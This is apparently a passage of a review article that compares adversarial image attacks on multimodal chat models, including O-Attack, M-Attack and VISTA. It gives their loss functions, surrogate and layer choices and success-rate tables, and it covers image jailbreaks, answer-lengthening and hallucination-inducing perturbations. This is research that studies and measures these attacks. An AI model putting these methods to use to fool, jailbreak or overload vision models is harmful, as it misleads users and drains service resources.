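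The short model names in tables of results can be misleading. Nie and colleagues' "Gemini 3.1" is a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, not Google's best model of that generation, and their "Claude 4.6" is Claude Sonnet 4.6. Several other models are "lite" or "tiny" versions. The main table includes a result for Grok 4.3, but the only Grok model in the list of identifiers is Grok 4.1 Fast.

The researchers reached the commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests from programs to models from many companies. Xu and colleagues instead submitted each photo to the online services by hand. A chat app may add its own instructions, resize or recompress the photo, or pass the question to a different model, so the same adversarial image could succeed through one route and fail through the other. None of the three teams reports results for the same images on the same model through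 both routes.

Companies can also update a service without changing its name. Nie and colleagues warn that the answers can depend on such updates and on text-generation settings, so even exact identifiers and a fixed prompt don't guarantee the same result. They recommend keeping the image pairs, captions, random seeds, model versions, settings and raw answers. The raw answers are especially useful because other researchers can rescore them by a different rule, even after the company withdraws the model.

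Another omission is a score for the unaltered photos. Nie and colleagues include one when they test whether O-Attack also disrupts answers to specific questions about the original photo. Six chat models had an average accuracy of 60.7% on unaltered photos and 16.1% on adversarial ones. Without the first number, the attack would seem responsible for the entire 84% error rate, but the models already got 39% wrong on unaltered photos, so the attack accounts for a drop in accuracy of about 45 percentage points.

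### Is the change invisible?

A success also requires that people still see the original picture, but the success rates don't test this. Most papers simply set a perturbation budget and treat anything within it as hard to see. A common measure of the actual change is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀( 255² / MSE )

MSE is the mean squared change in the colour values on the scale from 0 to 255. A higher PSNR means less noise, and a drop of 10 decibels means ten times the MSE. If an attack with a budget of 16/255 changes every value by the full 16 steps, the MSE is 256 and the PSNR is about 24 decibels. Ordinary photo compression usually keeps the PSNR above 30 decibels.

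Most attacks don't use the whole budget. The average changes that Li and colleagues report correspond to a PSNR of about 29 decibels for M-Attack, 26 for AnyAttack and 24 for the optimisation method from the Bard study. M-Attack adds the least noise of the three and is the most successful, so a stronger attack doesn't have to add more noise.

Xu and colleagues compared seven attacks at the same budget by PSNR and SSIM, which measures how well a picture's structure survives. UnivIntruder came third by PSNR and fourth by SSIM. CGNC did best on both, which the researchers attribute to its smoothing out fine noise. But CGNC was much less successful on the commercial services, so it helps to compare success rates and visibility together.

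Neither measure can replace human judgement. Xu and colleagues' ten volunteers could see most perturbations at 32/255 but called only 32.7% of those images abnormal. People evidently accept a lot of odd texture in a photo without suspecting anything. This result supports the claim that the images would pass a casual glance, but not the claim that the change is invisible.

The test was small, with 100 images spread across the whole range of budgets. The volunteers were experts who probably knew what to look for, so ordinary users might notice less. On the other hand, the volunteers named the main object and rated the image as a whole, but were not asked whether they could also see a faint hen.

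GPT-4o apparently could, since nearly a third of its answers that mentioned a hen described it as an overlay.

Image size also affects how noticeable an attack is. M-Attack works on photos of 224 by 224 pixels, about the size of a thumbnail, while phone photos are typically several thousand pixels wide. Noise that is hard to see in a thumbnail may become obvious when someone enlarges it, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that perturbations can be easier to detect at high resolution. A very small photo may also look suspicious in some settings.

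### Would a faint copy of the target work as well?

The most successful perturbations often resemble the target image. When Nie and colleagues amplified O-Attack's perturbations to make them visible, they found clear outlines and whole objects from the target. Li and colleagues designed M-Attack to produce recognisable pieces of the target. The chat models may therefore simply be describing a picture that is faintly present.

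A simple way to test this would be to blend the two images:

x′ = (1 − w)x + w · x_t

Here x is the original photo, x_t is the target image, and w is the target's weight. Colour values range from 0 to 1, so no value can change by more than w, and a weight of 16/255 always stays within the usual budget. The result is the original photo with the target on top at about 6% opacity. A stronger version would keep only the target's outlines and increase their contrast until they use the full budget.

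None of the three papers includes such a blend in its comparisons. AttackVLM succeeded in only about 2% of attempts on GPT-4o at 16/255, so the budget alone doesn't explain the results. But AttackVLM's perturbations contain almost nothing recognisable from the target, so we can't infer from its success rate how well a faint copy of the target would work.

The models' answers offer some support for the blending explanation. When the original showed a toy fire engine and the target showed geese, several models described geese or ducks beside a colourful dock or boat. Gemini 3.1 described a duck superimposed on a toy-like structure, which is roughly how someone might describe a double exposure. UnivIntruder's results are harder to explain this way, because it starts from the word "hen" and has no target picture to copy. Its perturbation could still contain hen-like shapes, since those would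 bring an image closer to "hen" in CLIP's embedding space.

If a plain blend succeeded nearly as often as M-Attack or O-Attack, the weakness would lie mainly in how chat models treat faint overlays, and an attacker would need only an image editor. If the blend almost always failed, the surrogates would be adding something beyond the outlines.

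## How often do the attacks work on the models of 2026?

Nie and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing O-Attack and six older no-query methods on 24 chat models. Every method was tested with the same 1,000 photos, a budget of 16/255 and a success threshold of 0.5. On the ten models they class as frontier commercial models, O-Attack succeeded in 77.1% of attempts on average. The best older method averaged 65.5%. M-Attack, which had fooled GPT-4o in 95% of attempts under a looser rule, averaged 36.2%.

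### How O-Attack works

O-Attack uses the same three CLIP surrogates as M-Attack and also aims at a target image. Like SGHA-Attack, it compares the attacked image with the target at several layers of each surrogate instead of only the last. CLIP's training matches images with captions only at the last layer, but Nie and colleagues found that several earlier layers also represent images and captions in similar ways. O-Attack therefore ignores the early layers, where images and text don't yet match, and uses the last 15 image layers and 5 text layers of the largest CLIP model, and the last 4 image layers and 2 text layers of each of the others.

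The program passes each layer's output through the encoder's usual final step, which turns it into an embedding in CLIP's shared space. It then computes two scores for each image layer:

image score = sim(altered photo, target image)

text score = sim(altered photo, target caption) − sim(altered photo, original caption)

The text score rises when the photo moves towards a description of the target or away from a description of what it actually shows. A language model writes five captions for each picture in advance. In each round, the program joins the start of one caption to the end of another so that the perturbation doesn't depend on exact wording.

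O-Attack also applies dropout to the surrogates, setting some of each network's internal values to zero at random. Engineers normally use dropout in training to stop a network from relying on a few of those values. It has a similar purpose here, because the perturbation has to work on a slightly different version of each surrogate every time. In each round, the program picks the share of values to drop at random, up to a cap. Over the 300 rounds, the cap rises from 10% to 15% for the largest CLIP model and from 5% to 10% for the other two.

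Each round also uses ten random crops. With three surrogates, that gives 30 image scores and 30 text scores after averaging over the layers. The program minimises this loss:

L = −μᵥ + λᵥσᵥ² + α( −μₜ + λₜσₜ² )

Here μᵥ and σᵥ² are the mean and variance of the image scores, μₜ and σₜ² are those of the text scores, and α, λᵥ and λₜ are weights. The variance terms penalise a perturbation that works well on some surrogates or crops and badly on others. For example, the loss favours three scores of 0.5 over scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, which have the same mean but a variance of 0.08. The uniform scores are probably the safer choice against an unknown model.

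An appendix gives a condition under which this reasoning holds. Suppose the victim's score is a weighted average of the surrogates' scores, with different weights from the attacker's. The victim's score is then at least:

μ − √κ · σ

The number κ is the average squared relative difference between the two sets of weights. With a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.1 and κ = 1, the victim's score can't fall below 0.4. But a commercial model may not behave like any weighted average of CLIP models, and Nie and colleagues say the result doesn't guarantee success on an unseen model.

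Their ablation tested most parts of the attack on six commercial models. The complete attack had an average success rate of 81.4%. Removing only dropout lowered this to 71.2%, and removing only the captions lowered it to 64.2%. Removing dropout and also using only the final image layer lowered it to 60.7%, so dropout and the extra layers each add about ten points.

It is unclear how much the variance penalty contributes, because every version of O-Attack in the ablation included it. A version without captions, extra layers or dropout still reached 59.8%, compared with 39.7% for M-Attack. However, that version apparently used ten crops per round while M-Attack uses one, which may explain much of the difference.

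The results depended surprisingly heavily on the exact dropout schedule. Three other schedules averaged between 72.7% and 75.8%, not much better than no dropout. Nie and colleagues compared the schedules on the same six commercial models they used for their main results, so the 81.4% may partly reflect tuning to those models. As with M-Attack, a strict no-query attacker couldn't have chosen the settings this way.

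O-Attack takes about four minutes per image on a single gaming graphics card, an RTX 4090. With three crops per round instead of ten, it takes about 86 seconds and has an average success rate of 71.7%. Even with only one CLIP model as the surrogate, O-Attack averaged 60.0%, compared with 46.2% for FOA-Attack with three CLIP models.

### Results on 24 models

These are the success rates on the ten commercial models for O-Attack and the four strongest older methods:

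| Model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 35.0% | 46.5% | 43.5% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 50.2% | 76.4% | 76.7% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 48.3% | 66.7% | 77.6% | 80.9% |
| Grok | 37.6% | 50.1% | 79.6% | 66.3% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40.9% | 41.4% | 77.9% | 77.7% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5% | 52.2% | 67.8% | 76.2% | 79.7% |
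| MiniMax M3 | 23.9% | 37.6% | 51.4% | 45.5% | 64.6% |
| GLM-4.6V | 52.2% | 58.1% | 83.0% | 81.6% | 84.7% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 31.1% | 40.6% | 59.8% | 53.6% | 62.3% |
| Step 3.7 | 17.0% | 26.5% | 46.3% | 47.2% | 70.6% |
| Average | 36.2% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 64.6% | 77.1% |

The other two methods, AnyAttack and Chain of Attack, averaged 2.1% and 0.6%.

O-Attack had the highest success rate on all 24 models, but its lead varied a lot. On GPT-5.4, it beat the best older method by 31 percentage points. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, it beat the best older method, MPCAttack, by only 5 points. On GLM-4.6V, the gap was less than 2 points, which could be due to chance.

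The label "commercial" is a little loose, because the companies behind Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.6V and MiMo V2.5 have published those models' parameters. Keeping the parameters secret doesn't seem to have protected the other models. O-Attack's success rate averaged 81% on the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models and 74% on the remaining six.

On the 14 models that Nie and colleagues call widely used, O-Attack averaged 81.7%. It did best on the open model LLaVA 1.6, at 95.5%, and worst on Seed 2.0 Lite, from the Chinese company ByteDance. The 49.2% on Seed was its lowest rate on any of the 24 models, but no other attack exceeded 23.4% there. Nie and colleagues don't explain why Seed was so resistant. In their examples, it described one altered photo as distorted and glitched and another as a surreal edited image, but it still named the target's boats and sheep.

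Nie and colleagues also tested two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in a separate experiment on reasoning. O-Attack succeeded 64% of the time on GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off. They also report that O-Attack can make chat models misjudge images in content moderation.

### Smaller budgets

A smaller budget weakened every attack. These are averages over six of the models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5):

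| Attack | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 12.2% | 29.7% | 39.7% |
| FOA-Attack | 14.7% | 34.3% | 46.2% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 33.2% | 55.7% | 69.2% |
| MPCAttack | 34.3% | 60.2% | 69.7% |
| O-Attack | 47.7% | 67.3% | 81.4% |

O-Attack changes the photo slightly more than M-Attack at the same budget, but the extra noise alone doesn't explain its higher success rate. At 12/255, O-Attack changed colour values by an average of about 7.8 steps out of 255 and succeeded 67.3% of the time, while M-Attack at 16/255 changed them by about 8.7 steps and succeeded 39.7% of the time.

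Results also differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. O-Attack fooled Kimi K2.5 only 25% of the time at 8/255, but 67% of the time at 12/255. On GPT-5.4, its success rate rose from 52% to 64%. A model that seems robust at one budget may therefore be easy to fool with slightly more noise. The tests at the two smaller budgets probably used only 100 photos, though, so differences of a few points mean little.

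### Answers to questions about the photo

Most of these tests have the model give a general description of a picture, but people often ask about one detail. The drop in accuracy from 60.7% to 16.1% under O-Attack was measured on questions about 300 photos in VQA v2, a public dataset of pictures and questions. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 21.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 45.2% to 7.4%.

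M-Attack reduced the average accuracy to 29.3%, although it had made the same six models describe the target in only 39.7% of attempts. If it had caused wrong answers only when the model described the target, accuracy would have fallen to about 37%. The comparison is rough because the photos were different, but it suggests that a perturbation can cause a wrong answer even when the model doesn't describe the target. An attacker who merely wants wrong answers may do better than the targeted success rates imply. The same amount of random noise might account for a small part of the drop, but Nie and colleagues didn't test this.

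### VISTA with and without queries

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents VISTA, an attack that concentrates the perturbation on the parts of a photo that most affect a chat model's answers. To find these parts, VISTA covers small areas of the photo with a grey square, one at a time, and records how the answers change. The no-query version runs this test on Qwen3-VL, an open model that attackers can run on their own computers, while the query-assisted version runs it on the victim system. Both versions then compute the perturbation using eight public encoders, most of them CLIP models.

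For each of 40 covered areas, the program gives the model three prompts. One requests a neutral description, one tests whether the model reports the target, and one misleadingly suggests that the target is there. With one more query for the uncovered photo, this makes 121 queries per image. The program then gives each area a score:

u = 0.40D + 0.25C + 0.20I + 0.15S

D measures how much the neutral description changes. C and I measure how much the model reports the target in response to the second and third prompts. S measures whether the neutral description moves from the original subject towards the target. If D is 0.5, C is 0.2, I is 0.4 and S is 0.1, the score is 0.345. The attack can use the full budget in areas with high scores and less in others.

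Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested 100 image pairs at 16/255, with a success threshold of 0.3:

| Attack | Queries to the victim | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 0 | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | 0 | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA, no-query | 0 | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA, query-assisted | 121 per image | 97% | 85% | 70% |

On GPT-5 and Gemini, the no-query version was no better than the older attacks. It did better on Claude, where the 95% confidence interval for its success rate was 54% to 73%, compared with 13% to 29% for FOA-Attack. Finding the sensitive areas also mattered most on Claude. Without that step, the query-assisted version's success rate fell from 70% to 19% on Claude, but only from 97% to 91% on GPT-5.

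Querying the victim model raised the success rate by only 4 to 6 percentage points, so the open model's answers were a good substitute. The queries are cheap, at about 15 to 21 cents per image, but sending more than 121 made little difference. With 361 queries, the success rate on Claude was 71%.

These results depend heavily on the threshold. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the query-assisted rates to 69% on GPT-5, 59% on Gemini and 31% on Claude. But a human check suggests that 0.3 isn't as lax as the judge's instructions make it sound. Three people who didn't know the judge's decisions assessed 300 answers to images from the no-query version. They counted 77.7% as successes, compared with the judge's 79.3%, and agreed with the judge on 93.7% of the answers.

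Answers were judged only on whether they matched the target's general meaning, and VISTA, the no-query attack, did less well on keywords. Only 35% of GPT-5's descriptions under VISTA matched at least two of the target's three keywords, compared with 63% under M-Attack. VISTA's successes on GPT-5 therefore seem to reproduce less of the target scene than M-Attack's do.

The query-assisted version also needs the full budget to work on Claude. At 8/255, it succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-5 and 46% on Gemini, but only 5% on Claude. O-Attack reached 40% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the same 8/255 budget, without queries and under the stricter threshold.

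### Are newer models harder to fool?

M-Attack's success rate fell from 95% on GPT-4o to 29.1% on GPT-5.4, but a different team ran the second test and used a success threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.3. The two rates alone therefore don't show how much of the drop comes from more robust models and how much from stricter scoring.

VISTA's results give some idea of how much the scoring matters. M-Attack succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-5 at a threshold of 0.3, so GPT-5 was no harder to fool than GPT-4o by that rule. Raising the threshold to 0.5 lowered the success rate of the query-assisted version of VISTA on GPT-5 by 28 points. If M-Attack's rate on GPT-4o fell by as much, it would be about 67%, still far above 29.1%. GPT-5.4 may be harder to fool, but M-Attack may also produce more borderline successes than VISTA, so its rate would fall further under the stricter rule.

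The results for Claude are even harder to reconcile. M-Attack succeeded 42.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Nie and colleagues' tests, but only 9% in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's. FOA-Attack's rates were 50.2% and 20%. The study with the lower rates used a looser threshold, which can't reduce the number of successes for the same set of answers, so something else must differ between the studies. The sample of 100 is too small to give precise rates, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain a gap this large. The teams may have used different images, surrogates or judge versions, or Anthropic may have changed how the service processes images.

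This disagreement matters for VISTA because its main advantage is on Claude. If the older attacks had done as well in VISTA's tests as in those by Nie and colleagues, VISTA's no-query version would have had a much smaller lead over FOA-Attack.

A fall in an old attack's success rate doesn't mean a model is safe. On GPT-5.4, AnyAttack succeeded 2.3% of the time, M-Attack 29.1% and O-Attack 77.2%, with the same budget and scoring rule. If Nie and colleagues had tested only the attacks from 2025, GPT-5.4 would have seemed fairly robust.

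### Other attacks from 2026

*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also uses layers before the final one. Its method, PRAF-Attack, selects layers whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as the final layer's. At those layers, it matches only the 60% of patches that already most resemble the target, so it doesn't force unrelated regions to match.

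PRAF-Attack also introduces the target's detail gradually. It first shrinks the target image to 56 by 56 pixels and enlarges it again, which leaves only a blocky version of the scene. It later repeats this at 112 by 112 pixels and finishes with the full 224 by 224. This is meant to make the perturbation match the target's overall layout before it can fit fine details that matter only to the surrogates. Wang and colleagues tested 1,000 image pairs on six open models and six commercial ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Claude 4.7. They report that PRAF-Attack transferred better than seven earlier attacks, including M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack.

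IAU-FOA, the attack in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, corrects a weakness in FOA-Attack. FOA-Attack has to match every group of patches with something in the target image, even if nothing there resembles it. A group showing sky may end up matched to part of a kitchen. IAU-FOA lets such groups carry less weight by reducing the penalty for departing from their fixed share:

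ρᵢ = 0.2 · rᵢ / r̄

Here rᵢ is group i's similarity to its closest match in the target, and r̄ is the average of these similarities. If three groups have similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, their penalties are 0.32, 0.24 and 0.04. The matching can then leave out the third group much more easily.

IAU-FOA also computes each step on five copies of the photo, which range from a quarter of its normal brightness to four times as bright and have random changes to the strength of each colour. This should help the perturbation survive differences in how companies process uploads. The main tests used six open models and six commercial ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and another test added five recent commercial models. According to the paper, IAU-FOA consistently outperformed earlier attacks.

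Nie and colleagues mention another new method, FRA-Attack, which works on the frequency content of the embeddings and gradients, but they didn't include it in their comparison. The tests of O-Attack, PRAF-Attack and VISTA don't compare these methods with one another, so they don't show which of the three is strongest. None of the success rates above come from tests of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, and the rates differ so much between the models tested that it's risky to assume similar rates for those three.

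## Why do attacks transfer, and which goals fail to?

Whether these attacks will work on newer models depends partly on why a perturbation computed on CLIP can mislead other systems. Three explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true. Models trained on similar data may learn similar features. Commercial systems may use encoders related to CLIP. The perturbation may also contain real features of the target, which any good vision model would detect.

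### Similar training, similar mistakes

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that networks trained on similar data give similar outputs for the same input, even when their representations, the numbers each network computes between input and output, look nothing alike. If they are right, a change to a photo's pixels should affect all such networks in much the same way, but a change to one network's representation is unlikely to have the same effect when made in another.

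Their proof uses two networks that always give the same output. The first computes:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the network's representation of photo x, and w is a list of weights that turns it into the output. The second network applies the same rotation to both, so its outputs are the same as the first network's.

Suppose the first network represents a photo as (3, 1) and has weights (1, 0), so its output is 3. Rotating both the representation and the weights by a quarter turn gives the second network's representation, (−1, 3), and weights, (0, 1), and its output is also 3. Adding (1, 0) to the first network's representation raises its output to 4, but adding it to the second network's representation gives (0, 3) and leaves the output at 3. A change to the photo itself would affect both outputs equally.

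Real representations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, so an accidental match is very unlikely. With a random rotation and H numbers, the effect on the second network has an average size of about √(2/(πH)) times the effect on the first. For H = 4,096, that is about 1.2%, and half the time the effect goes in the wrong direction.

The proof is less informative about attacks on inputs because it assumes that the two networks agree on every possible image. Real networks may agree on ordinary photos and still disagree on adversarial ones. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting values. Pixel perturbations fooled networks that weren't used to compute them about as often as those that were, or slightly less often. Changes to internal layers transferred far less. Of these, changes to the earliest layer tested transferred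 best, perhaps because the networks haven't diverged much by that point.

This supports the explanation, but the ten networks had the same design and training photos. An attacker's surrogate and a commercial model are much less alike. The tests of UnivIntruder are more realistic, and in them the methods that relied on ImageNet surrogates did badly on commercial services. Commercial models probably learned partly from captioned web pictures like CLIP's. Szegedy and colleagues had already found some transfer between networks trained on different data, so the training photos don't have to be identical.

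### How closely do surrogates resemble their victims?

To compare the insides of two models, researchers need a measure that works even when one model uses 512 numbers per photo and the other uses 1,024. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) does this by comparing how the models arrange the same set of photos:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

Each row of X is the first model's representation of one photo, and the matching row of Y is the second model's representation of the same photo. Both matrices have the average of each column subtracted. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Equivalently, you can list the dot products between every pair of photos for each model, then take the cosine similarity of the two lists. The result is 1 when the arrangements match and 0 when they have nothing in common.

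Suppose one model represents a cat, a dog and a car as the numbers 1, 1 and −2, so the two animals are together and the car is far away. A second model uses −1, −1 and 2. The numbers differ, but the distances between them are the same, and the CKA is 1. A third model uses 1, −2 and 1, which puts the cat with the car. Its CKA with the first model is only 0.25.

Nie and colleagues used this measure to compare two of O-Attack's CLIP surrogates with the open chat models LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL-3.5. They ran 1,000 captioned photos from COCO through the models and examined the last five layers of each encoder. The surrogates and the chat models were not most similar at their final layers. For example, CLIP-G/14, the largest surrogate, matched InternVL-3.5 better at some earlier pairs of layers than at the final pair. O-Attack therefore targets many late layers.

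A high CKA doesn't prove that an attack will transfer. Nie and colleagues measured CKA on ordinary photos, so their result doesn't show whether the models also respond similarly to perturbed ones. They acknowledge that CKA can't establish how well their surrogates approximate an unseen victim.

Gupta and colleagues found that some pairs of independently developed language models had a CKA as high as 0.99, yet attacks on internal representations rarely transferred between such models. Rotating a model's representations doesn't change CKA, but in the proof above it is enough to stop this kind of attack. Cosine similarity between the models' representations was more informative. It was below 0.05 for independent models and above 0.9 for fine-tuned versions of a single model, and the attacks did transfer between those versions.

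The layer comparison also covers only open models, because outsiders can't inspect the internal layers of GPT or Claude. A similar resemblance in closed models is an inference, though O-Attack's results on them are consistent with it.

### Do the victims contain a relative of CLIP?

A shared encoder would easily explain transfer, and some open models clearly have one. LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP encoder, and O-Attack had its highest success rate on the next version, LLaVA 1.6. The pattern was even stronger for Zhang and colleagues' adversarial hubs, which worked well on models closely related to a surrogate and almost never on the others.

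O-Attack's success rates on the 24 chat models are spread fairly evenly between 49% and 96%, and these models come from many companies and have different designs. If O-Attack depended on a shared encoder in the same way, its results should also split into two groups. A related encoder probably helps, but it doesn't seem to be necessary for a strong attack. The companies behind the closed models haven't published enough about their encoders to settle the question.

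O-Attack did much better with three CLIP models as surrogates than with one, but adding a fourth raised its average success rate by less than one percentage point. The gain from using three suggests that O-Attack works better when it targets something the surrogates have in common, since attacking a single CLIP model might be enough if the victims contained a close copy of it.

### Traces of the target

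O-Attack's perturbations show clear outlines when amplified, which suggests that chat models may be responding to a faint version of the target. For the same three image pairs, the perturbations from AnyAttack, M-Attack and FOA-Attack were fragmented or full of irregular fine patterns, and these attacks were less successful. But three pairs are a small sample, and the methods differ in other ways that affect success.

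The models' answers are also consistent with this explanation. In one example, the original photo showed a butterfly and the target showed a person in bed with cats. The models there all described someone in bed with at least one cat but disagreed about the details. LLaVA mentioned one cat, while Molmo 2 mentioned three and a tiger-striped blanket. When the original showed a camera and the target a busy street, Seed 2.0 described a composite scene.

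Shared features could produce the same agreement without any visible traces. Testing a plain blend of the two images would help distinguish these explanations, but the main studies didn't do this. The answer matters to companies because replacing an encoder might remove a weakness inherited from CLIP, but it wouldn't remove real traces of cats from the picture. A model with sharper vision might detect those traces more easily, though it might also be better at recognising them as an overlay, as GPT-4o sometimes did with UnivIntruder's hen.

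### Image jailbreaks

All three explanations concern what a picture seems to show. An attacker may instead want the model to write an exact sentence, produce an extremely long answer, or comply with a request it would normally refuse. Images made for this last purpose are called image jailbreaks.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open chat models, which combined different language models with image encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP. The researchers computed each image on one model or a group of models, then tried it on others. They used Claude 3 Opus to score how far the answers complied with harmful requests.

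The images always worked on the models used to compute them. Attacking eight models at once took no more steps than attacking one. But the images had almost no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. The researchers then tried victims that were nearly identical to the models they had attacked:

| Victim | Effect on the victim |
|---|---|
| Different model, after attacking one model | Little or none |
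| Different model, after attacking eight models | Little or none |
| Same starting point, trained on additional data | Score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% |
| Same model, trained for three passes through the data instead of one | Score of about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack |
| Same components, trained in two stages instead of one | None |
| Near-copy of eight attacked models | Close to the maximum, except for the model trained in two stages |

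For comparison, the score on the attacked model was about 87.5%, so two more passes through the same training data were enough to undo most of the attack. This attack is far more fragile than the attacks on picture descriptions, which can transfer from CLIP to chat models made by different companies.

Schaeffer and colleagues infer from the two-stage result that the way image information enters the language model plays a critical role in transfer. In these models, the projection layer between the image encoder and the language model is a small network called an adapter. Two-stage training first adjusts only the adapter, then the adapter and the language model together. Single-stage training adjusts both from the beginning. The models started with identical parts, so the difference in training was enough to stop the transfer.

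They also suggest that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. A 512 by 512 image has 786,432 colour values, each with 256 possible settings, so there are roughly 10^1,900,000 possible images. An attack that adds 20 tokens of text has only about 10^100 possibilities. The optimisation can easily find an image that exploits quirks of all eight surrogates but doesn't work on other models. Restricting the search matters for misdescription attacks too, as UnivIntruder's dependence on random transformations showed.

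### Why images that change descriptions behave differently

Gupta and colleagues explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer by treating text as the real input of a chat model. An image reaches the language model only as a list of internal numbers, so changing the image is like changing a representation inside the model. They tested this on 16 open models from the same family. Text attacks computed on two models often worked on the other 14, with success rates from 0% to 100%. Attacks seemed to transfer better between models that shared a language model, while sharing an image encoder made little or no difference.

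They also compared how the models represent 100 ordinary images. Just after the adapter, no two models had similar representations. By the last layer of the language model, models with the same language model had very similar representations again. These models therefore encoded a picture differently at first but arrived at similar interpretations of it.

M-Attack and O-Attack alter images and do transfer, so the claim that image attacks are attacks on representations can't be literally true for every goal. Whether an attack transfers probably depends on what the attacker optimises. M-Attack and O-Attack make a photo look like the target to an image encoder, and any competent chat model has to turn a picture of cats into a description of cats, however its adapter encodes the picture. An image jailbreak has to trigger an unusual response in the language model. No picture has a natural meaning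 that would do this in every model, so the jailbreak has to rely on how the particular models it was made for encode images.

This reading also fits the 2023 tests on Bard, in which images aimed at public encoders worked more often than images made to produce a chosen sentence. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a similar failure by Bailey and co-authors, who made images to control a model's output for purposes other than jailbreaking. Bailey's team computed the images on two models together but couldn't show that they worked on others. O-Attack's effect on content moderation also fits, because the model only has to misread the picture.

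However, no study has compared the two goals with the same method and victims. The jailbreak tests used open models from 2024 or earlier and fairly simple optimisation. Schaeffer and colleagues say they lacked the computing power for more sophisticated attacks, and don't claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. Gupta and colleagues note that their analysis covers only models with adapters. Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo worked on both papers, but Rando and co-authors independently failed to find transfer too.

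Other researchers have reported more success. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Niu and co-authors that claims some transfer between open models, although they point to important differences from their own tests. Nie and colleagues cite a 2026 conference paper by Lin and co-authors whose title includes the phrase "transferable visual jailbreaking attacks". The evidence shows that in 2024 image jailbreaks were much harder to transfer than wrong descriptions, but not that this will last.

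### Answers that don't end

*LingoLoop Attack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows that altered images can make chat models produce extremely long answers. The company pays for the computing time each answer uses, so a few such images could waste money or slow the service for everyone else.

A chat model finishes an answer by producing an invisible end marker. Fu and colleagues found that the marker is much more likely after a punctuation mark than after an adjective. Their attack therefore lowers the probability of ending most strongly where the model would naturally stop:

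L = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ

The loss is the average of wᵢpᵢ over the N tokens in the answer, where pᵢ is the probability of ending at step i and wᵢ is a weight based on the grammatical type of the previous token. If two steps have ending probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 and weights of 1 and 0.2, the loss is (0.4 + 0.02)/2, or 0.21. Lowering the first probability reduces the loss five times as much as lowering the second by the same amount. Another part of the attack shrinks the model's internal numbers, which makes the model more likely to repeat itself in a loop.

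With full access to the open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the attack raised the average answer length from 67 tokens to 1,020, just below the limit of 1,024. An earlier attack, Verbose Images, raised it to 395, while random noise had almost no effect. On InternVL3-8B, the new attack raised the average from 76 tokens to 554.

These figures are for attacks on models whose parameters the attacker had. LingoLoop works by changing the language model's internal values and its probability of ending the output, so by Gupta and colleagues' argument, its effects should be weaker on unrelated models. Fu and colleagues say that LingoLoop transfers better than earlier attacks, and they include commercial models in their transfer tests. Their threat model also covers an easier case, in which a company builds its product on a public model. An attacker who guesses which model it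 is can compute the image on the same model or a similar one.

### Invented details

An attacker may also be satisfied if the model describes the right picture but adds things that aren't there. In *Mirage in the Eyes*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to increase such hallucinations by exploiting attention sinks, which are tokens that a model weights heavily when it writes everything that follows. These are often full stops or articles, which have little meaning of their own. In the open models they studied, the text after a sink tended to match the picture less closely than the text before it.

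One attack finds the token in the answer whose representation is most similar to the average of the image and the prompt. It then adjusts the image so that later tokens attend more to that token and less to the others. The attacker doesn't have to choose a false detail in advance, since any invented object, attribute or relationship counts as a success.

Attacks with full access to the model and a perturbation budget of at most 8/255 made it hallucinate up to 75.74% of the words in an answer, as judged by GPT-4 against human annotations. The answers didn't become much longer, so length alone doesn't explain the extra errors.

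The researchers also tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and report that the attack transferred to commercial services. The paper's introduction reports increases of up to 10.90% in hallucinated sentences and 12.74% in hallucinated words, but doesn't say which models these figures come from. Even if they come from the commercial services, the effect is modest for an attack that counts any false detail as a success. But the perturbation budget was at most half the usual 16/255, and O-Attack also loses much of its strength at 8/255. The small effect may therefore be due to both the fainter perturbation and the choice of goal.

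## Which defences help?

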